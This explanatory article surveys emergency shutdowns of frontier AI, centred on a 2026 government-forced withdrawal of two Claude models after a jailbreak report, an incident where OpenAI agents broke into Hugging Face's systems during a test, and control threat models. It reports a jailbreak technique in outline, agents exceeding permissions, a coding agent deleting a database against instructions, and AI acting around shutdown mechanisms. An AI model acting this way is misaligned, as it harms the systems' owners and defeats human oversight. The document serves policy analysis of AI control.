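# Forced emergency shutdowns of advanced AI and what they would cost

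## What counts as an emergency shutdown of AI?

An emergency shutdown of artificial intelligence happens when an incident, an order or an attack forces operators to stop AI systems within minutes, hours or days. The term applies mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every customer after a US government directive. A month later Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt machinery from escalators to railways, Perez (2026) objects to the image of a switch. Perez argues that stopping is an institutional practice rather than a device, because somebody must hold the authority, have the evidence and know which part of the system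 to cut.

An emergency shutdown differs from other stops in being fast and forced. OpenAI already has a rule for the fastest kind, which it adopted after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, staff who receive an alert about a dangerous agent must now pause its activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A stop under that rule counts as an emergency shutdown even though OpenAI carries it out on its own systems, because an incident can force a company to act just as a ministry can.

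A pause is a time-limited stop that a developer imposes on its own training, use or release of models, at a time it chooses. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model (the first and usually largest stage of training) from November to January. According to Amodei, no particular incident prompted the delay, and customers kept all the current models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). A borderline case came in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, but Perez notes that development continued. A test result prompted that stop, but OpenAI set its extent, so "pause" seems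 a better term for it than "emergency shutdown".

A halt is a lasting stop to frontier development across many developers or states. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for a worldwide halt to building and deploying frontier systems until the field has good grounds to think that progress can resume without catastrophe. That could take decades. They call the technical, legal and institutional capacity to impose such a halt an "off switch", and want states to build it even while governments disagree about whether a halt is necessary.

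An emergency shutdown may be the first stage of a longer halt. In one proposed sequence, authorities deal with an acute danger, such as a system that has copied itself out of its developer's computers, then gain months or years through a temporary stop, and then impose a long moratorium. But an emergency shutdown can also end within a week, with the model back in service. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also treats emergency shutdown as a separate capacity, which includes tasks such as identifying the physical hardware a rogue system is running on.

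Models can also become unavailable because of ordinary outages or planned retirement. In an outage, a server fails or an update goes wrong, and for the first hour users may not be able to tell this from an emergency shutdown. But the operator restores a broken service as soon as it can. After an emergency shutdown, the operator may have to leave the service off even if it could restore it at once, because of the order or danger that prompted the shutdown. In a planned retirement, the developer withdraws an old model on a date it has announced, which gives customers time to test a replacement that they would not have in an emergency.

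### What there is to stop

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines them as the parameters that determine a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute (specialised chips and the data centres that house them) can run the model. Running it to answer a request or carry out a task is called inference.

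An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. Perez gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model only outputs a request, and a separate program, which holds the account password, sends the email. That program is conventional software, so revoking the password, closing the account or cutting the connection will stop it, whatever the model produces.

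The company that trains a model is often not the one that serves it to customers, and the user is separate from both. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats this separation as a feature of inference that the training stage did not have. The separation also spreads the means of shutting a model down across different parties.

| What stops | Who can stop it | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | The developer, or the operator of the data centre that hosts the run | Every model already in service |
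| The developer's internal use of a model | The developer | The public service, and other models inside the company |
| Public inference on one model | The developer, or a cloud company that serves the model | Other models, and customers' agent programs with actions already under way |
| A single agent | The customer that deployed it, or the operator of the server its program runs on | The same model for everybody else |
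| Access for one group of users | Whoever manages the accounts, usually the developer or the deploying company | The model for all other users |
| Copies of the weights | The holder of each copy | Every copy in other hands |
| A data centre | Its operator or the electricity utility | Programs and copies of the model in other places |

The middle column does not list states because a state rarely controls the equipment directly. Instead, it orders one of the listed parties to act.

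Stops at the top of the table are nearly invisible from outside. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that when Anthropic delayed its pretraining run, it also held back the full internal deployment of an advanced model for more testing, while smaller-scale research continued. Nobody outside the company lost a service. But stopping internal use can slow development even if no training run ends, because developers use their newest models to work on the next ones. Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) reports that Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future models.

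Public inference gives a developer the most options for intervening. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a company that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. But if the model stops answering, the programs that run agents built on it stay up, and they may still carry out instructions they have already received from the model.

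Shutdowns can be much more selective when they target individual agents. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a customer's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. According to the company, as quoted by Axios, the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

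Stopping a single AI agent can involve several parties, as with OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes a dot as always on, with its own cloud computer for web tasks and access to the user's connected Google, Microsoft or iCloud mail and calendar. With permission, it signs in to websites using a password manager, and it pays through a wallet that OpenAI built with card companies, where the user confirms each payment. To stop a dot, the user could withdraw a permission, the mail provider could refuse the connection, and OpenAI could shut down the cloud computer or keep the model from answering. If only one of them acts, the agent's program may try another route, which is the weakness Perez finds in cutting off a single tool. None of these steps recalls a message the dot has already sent or undoes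 a change it has made in somebody's records.

An order to block one group of users can shut down a model for everyone if the company can't tell who belongs to the group. The US directive of June 2026 covered foreign nationals, and because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, its models became unavailable to everyone. A Chinese technical standard of 2024 uses a test that is easier to apply. The provider suspends any user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day, and other users keep their access.

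Cutting the power to a data centre is the bluntest measure, because it also shuts down everything else running there. Perez warns that it may also destroy the logs investigators would need to reconstruct what happened. Export controls give states less control over chips than it might appear, since they govern who may acquire a chip, not what it does once installed.

Being able to shut a system down is also different from having the authority to do it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) asks every organisation that builds or uses frontier systems to name who can stop a training run, a deployment or a running agent, not just recommend a stop or request a delay. Its model is a rocket launch, where each station answers in turn and one "no-go" is enough to stop the launch. Enforcement also depends on who runs the model. Of twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference, Ansari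 rates fifteen as already having a commercial technical basis, assuming a cooperative company runs the model, but none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### How far a stop reaches

Emergency shutdowns differ most in scope, and five levels cover the range.

- Agent level: one agent stops, or one session or customer account.
- Model level: one model goes offline for everyone who uses it, and the developer's other models stay up.
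- Company level: everything one developer runs goes down.
- Country level: all frontier AI in one country stops.
- World level: all frontier AI stops everywhere.

A country-level shutdown can mean two things, which are easily confused. A government may order the developers on its territory to stop, or it may stop people on its territory from using frontier AI. If the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, gave the first kind of order, customers around the world would lose access. A country without a frontier developer could give only the second kind, and the models would keep running for everyone else.

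The levels measure a stop's reach, but stops also vary in depth and length. Barnett and Scher similarly expect their off switch to have settings for different durations and different kinds of AI activity. A shallow model-level stop only turns off inference. S.B. 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024, defined a much deeper "full shutdown" as an end to the training run, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. The level ordered also doesn't always match the level that results. The June 2026 directive named a group of users but led to a model-level stop.

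In a shutdown at the lower levels, a second model, older software or a human procedure takes over. In a company-level shutdown, all the company's customers have to find a replacement at a competitor at the same time. Country-level and world-level shutdowns, both still hypothetical, would leave no frontier model to fall back on.

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users in early December 2026, according to OpenAI figures reported by Mediasat. Three years earlier it had 100 million weekly users, according to OpenAI disclosures collected in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five that Google handles, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that it has not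 explained the comparison. There is less data on business use. IT之家 reports more than nine million paying business users of ChatGPT in February 2026, but the December total combines business and consumer plans. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November, also without separating the two. These user and customer counts all come from the companies themselves. They give an upper bound on how many people would notice a company-level shutdown, but are little help in estimating how many firms could not keep working during one.

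### Why there is no single plug

An operator can turn off a single server, but a powerful AI system runs across many computers, as Axios points out. Large developers also sell the same model through more than one cloud company. An AI agent's program and the model it calls usually run on servers that belong to different firms.

Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. A halt at any one of them leaves something running elsewhere. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents coordinated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify, so Perez adds that store as a seventh place to intervene.

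Older technologies give some idea of what a proper stop would involve. Anyone can press the red button on an escalator, and stopping it usually makes it safer. A chemical plant has to be shut down in a set order, since a sudden cut can release gas or pressure that the operators want to contain. Stopping one train affects the trains behind it, so drivers and controllers must coordinate. According to Perez, agentic AI combines the difficulties of the chemical plant and the railway. It also has a difficulty of its own, because a capable system may work out how the stop operates and act around it.

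All this assumes that the developer still controls the model. It has no control over downloaded copies of an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and other people can modify those copies, remove their safeguards or pass them on without the developer's knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds no way to roll back all existing copies once the weights are public, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that nobody can monitor such models centrally. The safety report also estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, shutting down today's best closed model would be effective only for a limited time, until a comparable open model exists that no one can withdraw.

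Researchers disagree about how much control over AI authorities can regain by controlling compute. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes shutdown as relatively straightforward technically if the systems are only in data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) extends the point to open-weight models, because running them at scale still requires central clusters of specialised chips, which most people cannot afford and where authorities can intervene. This would no longer be true if peer-to-peer networks became able to run large models on scattered machines. *The Closing Window* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that frontier models are small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster. It adds that even if only a limited group had received the weights, verifying that no one had copied them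 further would be extremely difficult.

Much of this disagreement is about the words "at scale". A service for hundreds of millions of people needs large data centres, so a state that can find them can end the service. If one hidden copy on a modest cluster is enough to do the damage, closing the large data centres would end public access but could leave that copy running.

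## What happened when frontier AI was stopped at short notice in 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and had withdrawn both from every customer by ten o'clock that Friday night. Both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was the public version. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its conversations and diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, as Perez describes. Less than three months before the release, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic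 releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

### Friday 12 June, hour by hour

Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells its models through its cloud business, raised the alarm. Its researchers were testing Fable 5 when they found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about an unrelated matter, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak that day, and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five more companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to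 Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Friday then went as follows, in US Eastern time.

- **Early in the day:** officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, according to an administration official quoted by Axios. Anthropic's side does not confirm this.
- **1 p.m.:** the government called and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but no details. This comes from a source at the company.
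- **5:21 p.m.:** Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that placed both models under export controls.
- **9:01 p.m.:** the programmer Simon Willison could still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps.
- **9:59 p.m.:** a script that Willison had set up to greet the model about once a minute got an error instead of an answer.

The last two entries, from Willison's (2026) *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, are the closest thing to an independent measurement of the shutdown. They also show that it took longer than the "90 minutes" in many headlines, which was the deadline in an ultimatum. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*, Anthropic could withdraw the models or face licensing restrictions. The deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. with both models still running. The restrictions arrived almost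 three hours later, with immediate effect and a warning of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic then took another 4 hours and 38 minutes to cut off Willison's access. Its executives spent part of Friday on the phone arguing with the administration, so that interval is weak evidence of how fast the company could have withdrawn a model if it had wanted to.

### Why a ban on foreigners stopped everyone

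The letter required government approval before Anthropic offered either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export". The requirement therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris, and it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company already kept its most advanced models from foreign adversaries, but it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time and the order was already in force, so it cut off access for everyone.

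Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official whose account suggests that the shutdown was intended, not an accident of drafting. The official said that Lutnick phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at President Trump's direction to say that the letter was coming. Amodei read it, realised that the models would have to go offline, and called back that night. Lutnick told him that this was the goal. The account rests on one unnamed official, but it fits the government's demand earlier that day to fix the jailbreak or remove the models. If it is accurate, officials wanted a complete withdrawal and used export controls to get it. Lawyers dispute whether that use of the controls was legal.

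### Was the jailbreak serious?

Amazon's researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known.

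Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including Haiku 4.5, an older and much less capable Claude model. Anthropic was testing a complaint against its own product, but outside specialists reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. A group of cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness.

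The government's case is harder to assess because little of it is public. Sources told Axios that the jailbreak gave access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. An official added that other companies' models posed no such threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. The official who described the Lutnick call said the government also ran its own tests, but Perez notes that it disclosed no specific finding.

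The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's tests covered what this one technique had extracted from the model, and the public evidence on that favours the company. The administration seems to have been more worried about what the model could do without its safeguards, since a jailbreak matters more when the underlying model is more dangerous. If the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was uniquely capable, a better jailbreak might extract something Haiku 4.5 could not produce, even though Haiku 4.5 could do the same exercise.

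Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so a small breach should expose only material in this "safety margin". Anthropic says Amazon's finding falls within that margin. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find one. The disagreement was therefore over how much risk of a future breach the government should accept, which Amazon's report could not resolve.

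### Did Anthropic have any warning?

Anthropic's side says the order came without warning. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government had not objected. US officials and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that until Friday's ultimatum the government had never indicated that it saw the export of Fable as a threat.

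Administration officials instead blame Anthropic for not taking the matter seriously. One source said the takedown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access rather than dismissing it as isolated. Officials also claimed, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Perez points out that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory clearance of new models, so it did not require Anthropic to get permission for the launch.

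Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already bad. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. The two sides then quarrelled over who could use Mythos. According to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan, the administration approved a list of 111 organisations and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says it cut off a global telecoms company soon after the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency pushed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

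Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of national-security hawkishness. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, blamed the company, saying it had described its product as a weapon until a government believed it. Kahn (2026) quotes both in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The history makes it likely that the jailbreak report reached officials who were ready to act. Their concern may still have been sincere, since the NSA was worried about Mythos before the report.

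Unnamed sources disagree about whether Anthropic first heard of the matter in the 1 p.m. call on Friday or had already spent hours in talks that morning. Even by the government's account, the company had less than a day's notice, and its customers had only the few hours between the first news of the directive and the cut-off.

### What customers and defenders lost

After the shutdown, programs that called Fable 5 got an error message. The one in Willison's log said that the model was unavailable and recommended Opus 4.8. The request was not forwarded to Opus 4.8, so somebody had to change the program before it would work again. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to search for internal tools, sales platforms, customer workflows and code-management systems that used either model, and to consider disabling or rerouting them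 until they could confirm lawful access. It also warned them not to assume that the order only affected products with "Mythos" in the name. A large firm could need days to check its systems, even if the repair was one line of code.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls the blackout unprecedented and "deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters. That is an impression, and none of these accounts includes a measurement of the working hours or sales that customers lost. The number of people affected is also uncertain. Anthropic spoke of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which may count everyone who had access to Fable 5 rather than only those who used it in its first three days.

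Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud platforms waited longest to get it back. When Anthropic restored its own service on 1 July, it promised only that it would re-enable the model on those platforms "as quickly as possible".

The directive made no exception for cyber-defenders, so they lost Mythos 5, the version built for their work, even though the whole purpose of Glasswing was to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. Some US organisations got the model back after two weeks, but other US partners and the international ones were still waiting at the start of July. Anthropic said that all its other models remained available. If that included the earlier Mythos model, which the first partners had used since April, those partners could continue with it. No one has published a count of the flaws that went unpatched, so the effect on security is unknown.

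The damage was small partly because the models had been public for only three days, too little time for most companies to test them and rebuild important work around them. Customers could also go back to Opus 4.8, which had come out only a couple of weeks before, and they had been content with that kind of model until 9 June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, Opus 4.8 cost half as much as Fable 5, which was priced at $10 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $50 per million of output. Customers who switched back lost some capability, but most could continue the work they had been doing the week before. The disruption would have been much worse if the directive had also covered Opus 4.8 or had arrived after six months of Fable 5.

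### How the models came back

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown spoke with Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, over the weekend, and by Sunday senior technical staff were in Washington. Axios reported that Brown became central to the talks because he could go through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods.

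Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. A US official told Axios that the company's first changes did not satisfy the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which were both examining them. Anthropic then made more changes, and says the final version blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also says that CAISI's researchers, who tested the old and new safeguards, consider them extraordinarily strong. Agency heads then gave their approval one after another.

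Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back online for users worldwide the next day, after an outage of between 18 and 19 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce.

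Nobody had publicly set conditions for restoring the models when they were shut down, so the two sides had to work them out in talks. The settlement was much more modest than the reported demand for safeguards that could not fail. It dealt almost completely with one known jailbreak technique, and Anthropic made promises to prepare for the next one. It promised to give government evaluators earlier access to important models, report significant jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing capacity for government research, and staff a round-the-clock team for jailbreak reports. It also began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic presents these as its own commitments, so it is hard to tell which of them the government required.

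Customers got back a slightly different product. The new classifier more often wrongly flags routine coding and debugging as dangerous, and those requests are then passed from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. This is a lasting drawback of the June order, though Anthropic says it will keep refining the classifier.

### What it cost Anthropic

The clearest official statement about the damage is an unquantified warning in the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. The prospectus lists the June restrictions among government actions that could happen again and could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also mentions possible "material revenue losses", but that phrase refers to February, when the government stopped using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk.

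Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, the filing reports revenue of $11.56 billion for the quarter that ended on 30 June and $16.96 billion for the next. Nearly all of the suspension fell in the earlier quarter, when revenue averaged about $127 million a day, or roughly $2.3 billion over 18 days. That figure covers every model Anthropic sold, and all except two stayed on sale, so the real loss must have been a fraction of it. The quarterly totals do not show how large a fraction.

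The suspension probably cost Anthropic only a small fraction of its revenue. Most subscribers were due to get Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, so for the first ten days of the outage Anthropic mainly lost sales to customers who paid by use, and some of them will have paid for Opus 4.8 instead. On the night of the order, Kahn thought it might put investors off the coming share offering. Revenue then rose 47 per cent in a quarter, and by the end of September more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the suspension, but these figures make severe commercial harm unlikely.

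Some costs would not appear as lost sales. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington for weeks of negotiation, and its foreign employees could not legally use its best models in their work.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The next forced stop came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal OpenAI test. About 1,200 agents took part in the test, and some 700 of them joined the intrusion. Although OpenAI was running the test, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the activity. Perez quotes a statement in which OpenAI credits Hugging Face's "security team and agents", so AI systems seem to have helped end the attack as well as carry it out.

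Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later, according to Perez.

In June, the US government knew which company to call about Fable 5 but spent most of a day getting it to act. Hugging Face, by contrast, needed no order and no agreement about the evidence, because any company may remove an intruder from its own servers. But it could protect only itself, because it had no control over the computers where the agents were running. Until somebody identified the agents' source, no outsider could have told OpenAI to turn them off. If the agents had moved on to a second target in those four days, that target would have had to detect and stop them too.

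In July, the victim had to stop the agent. After this incident, OpenAI adopted a 30-minute rule that makes the company running the agent responsible for stopping it.

### Delays and partial stops

While Anthropic's engineers were negotiating in Washington, the administration also asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6 over cybersecurity concerns. Perez recounts that OpenAI complied under protest, although the request rested on voluntary agreements. Reports of the delay appeared on 26 June, and the model was out by 9 July. In between, according to a source quoted by Axios, OpenAI held daily technical discussions with officials but did not know what they were discussing with Anthropic.

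A delayed release is much easier to absorb than a withdrawal because customers cannot build their work around a model before they have it. OpenAI's users lost nothing they already had, and the burden fell on the company, which was delayed by about two weeks. If the administration had decided on Fable 5 a week earlier, before the launch, it could have had the same talks with Anthropic without disconnecting any customers.

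OpenAI's August pause on Astra was narrower still, since it covered only part of the company's internal work on an unreleased model. Both that pause and Anthropic's training delay in November were precautionary.

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | Notice | Scope | Duration | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | The Trump administration, through the Commerce Department | A 90-minute ultimatum, then an order with immediate effect | Two models, for all customers worldwide | 2 weeks for some US users of Mythos 5; 18 to 19 days for Fable 5; longer on cloud platforms | New safeguards that satisfied several agencies |
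| Hugging Face intrusion, July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | Hugging Face | None | The agents' activity on Hugging Face's systems | Permanent; the source stayed unknown for 4 days | None, since the intrusion had no legitimate use to restore |
| Release of GPT-5.6, June to July | A government request over cybersecurity | OpenAI, under protest | The request came before release | One planned release, no existing service | About 2 weeks | Technical discussions with officials |
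| Internal work on Astra, August | OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability | OpenAI | At OpenAI's discretion | Only work that fell short of stricter security controls | Varied with the work; other development continued | Compliance with the stricter controls |

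## What could force a sudden shutdown?

Three things triggered the stops of June and July 2026: a danger discovered after release, a government order, and agents that exceeded their permissions. Researchers have described several other triggers, mostly in hypothetical scenarios. Depending on the trigger, the time to act ranges from months to seconds, and in some cases turning off the model would no longer help.

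### Triggers that start with the AI

An agent can exceed its permissions in the middle of an ordinary task when it meets an obstacle and gets past it with a password or route that nobody meant it to use. The first visible sign is an odd entry in a log, possibly someone else's, as at Hugging Face. There may be no time to react. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) mentions a coding system that wiped a production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. Regaining control of the system was simple, but the data had already been lost.

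A dangerous capability can also surface after release, when a tester or customer gets a model to do something its developer had missed. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to expect this: detection relies on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, outsiders check little of it, and a model may behave differently in use than in a test. The first sign is usually a report, and the time left to respond depends on who else knows the method. Fable 5 went offline the day after Amazon's chief executive told officials about the jailbreak. If somebody posts a method publicly, attackers can start using it as soon as the developer can start responding.

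Many systems can also fail together even when each is doing roughly what its owner wanted. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls this a cascade event and compares it to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse before anyone can intervene. The first sign would be a sudden swing in prices or in the load on a power grid, with seconds or minutes left to act. Gruetzemacher cites a real case from January 2026 in which agents coordinated in ways nobody had planned, involving OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, and Moltbook, a social network for such agents. The case shows unplanned coordination, which is one ingredient of a cascade, but it doesn't show a crash.

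*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which the major AI providers fail at the same time, disabling banks, hospitals and food distributors that depend on them. An order to stop would be of little use then, because the models would already be down.

### Triggers that come from outside

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer's own model keeps running as before, but the thief has a copy that the developer can't monitor. The first sign may be an unusual flow of data out of the developer's network. The developer can still cut the connection during the copying, though this may also take down the public service. Once the copy is complete, a shutdown is too late to prevent the theft. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax" and think well-resourced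 states could easily access their information.

The first sign of a mass-harm attack might be its victims. In one scenario from Wilkinson and colleagues, a small group uses AI to engineer and release a pathogen. Doctors would notice the disease, investigators would look for its source, and someone might discover only later that a model had helped. A government that shut the model down at that stage would be trying to prevent a second attack, because the shutdown could not help anyone already infected. It might also have to act while people still disputed the cause. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from the COVID-19 pandemic that crises with contested origins are among the least likely to lead governments to cooperate.

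A court or regulator can order a shutdown even if no harm has occurred. The first sign is a complaint, an inquiry or a phone call, and the order sets the deadline. The June directive took effect immediately. An ordinary lawsuit gives more warning because the judge hears both sides before ruling, but courts can also issue urgent orders.

Loss of electricity or of a cloud service stops a model as soon as any backup runs out. This is usually an ordinary outage, but an attack on the supply can make it an emergency shutdown. Losing access to new chips takes much longer to have an effect, since the installed ones keep running. Hendrycks and Khoja believe powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Such a block would hold back new training runs long before it shut down an existing service.

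### Would states sabotage each other's AI?

A rival state could attack an AI project. Barnett and Scher describe attacks of increasing severity, from cyberattacks and model poisoning (corrupting a model so that it malfunctions) to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The first sign of a milder attack might be a training run that keeps failing for no clear reason, while a missile would give only minutes of warning.

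*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that alone possessed superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might develop weapons that cancelled out its rivals' nuclear deterrent, and those rivals could not rely on a promise that it would hold back. They could probably disrupt the project, because frontier development needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to make the bid.

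Under MAIM, states threaten to wreck an AI project before it succeeds, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to US action against Iran's nuclear programme. Their clearest candidate for a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and build their own successors.

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), an attack could knock out the computers, or a government that feared an attack could order its own developer to stop. Barnett and Scher think the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves, if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it.

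Seeing what the other side is doing may be the hardest part. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, since a better algorithm can matter just as much. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior US officials in January 2025, although Washington had watched China's AI industry for years. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and recommend sabotage. Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, that work spread over many laboratories is hard to follow, and that spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its secrets.

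Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM. They want states to agree on inspections and make their red lines clear, so that fewer attacks result from a misreading. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a policy, but it implies that, without such agreements, states might shut down harmless projects by mistake.

Others doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who argue that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it might as well carry on and hope the rival doesn't succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that carried on would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

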